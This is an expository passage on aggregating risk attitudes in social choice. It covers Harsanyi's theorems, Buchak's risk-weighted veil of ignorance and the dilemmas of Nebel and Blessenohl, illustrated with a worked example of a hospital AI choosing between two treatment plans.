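Harsanyi proposed two ways of turning individual preferences into a ranking for a group, in papers of 1953 and 1955 (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). In the 1953 version, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximizes expected utility, she ranks societies by their average utility. Under the 1955 theorem, which does not involve an observer, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

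*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) keeps the impartial observer but makes her risk-avoidant. With r(p) = p², a society in which two people each have 2 units of well-being is worth 2 to her. A society in which they have 4 and 0 is worth only 1, because the worse-off person gets three quarters of the weight. This gives priority to the worse off without adding a principle about equality. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

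Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) describes a different problem, which arises when the outcomes for society are uncertain. Suppose Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p². Under the first policy, Ann gets 25 units for certain and Bob gets a coin toss for 100 or nothing, which he also values at 25. Under the second, each gets 24 for certain. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. The observer, however, has an even chance of being either of them. As in the tie-breaking example, mixing a certain 25 with the toss lowers the value, here to 18.75. This is less than 24, so she chooses the second policy, which neither Ann nor Bob prefers.

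In 2020 Simon Blessenohl presented a dilemma that doesn't depend on an observer. If people have different attitudes to risk, we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. For example, suppose a hospital's AI system is choosing between two treatment plans for Ann and Bob. A coin toss stands for the medical uncertainty, and the numbers are months of good health.

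| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Second plan | 101 | 41 | 1 | 41 |

Ann has r(p) = p², so the second plan is worth 1 + ¼ × 100, or 26 months, to her, and she prefers the first plan's certain 40 months. Bob is risk-neutral. The first plan is worth 50 months to him and the second is worth 41, so he also prefers the first.

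But if the coin lands heads, the second plan gives one patient 101 months and the other 41, instead of 100 and 40. If it lands tails, the second plan gives them 41 and 1, instead of 40 and 0. Unless it matters which of them gets the larger amount, the second plan is certain to turn out better.

Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids choosing against everyone's wishes, but only by treating the patients differently. Suppose Ann maximizes expected utility and her utility is the square root of her months, so she still prefers the first plan. If we add Bob's months to her utility, the sum on heads is about 106 for the first plan and 51 for the second. The sum favours giving the larger amount to Bob, even though giving it to Ann would leave an extra month for each of them. Other weights don't solve the problem. The sum always ranks the first plan higher on average, so it must also do so on at least one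 side of the coin. Cibinel argues in *Welfare and Autonomy under Risk* that theories which respect people's choices under risk either neglect the value of welfare in some way or give people different priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when no risk is involved.

*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a solution based on the complaints each person could make. One could use this approach to argue for the first plan. If the coin lands tails, Bob gets nothing, but the system took a gamble he wanted. Under the second plan, Ann would be left with one month after asking for a guaranteed 40, and it would be little comfort to her that Bob was doing better than she would have done.
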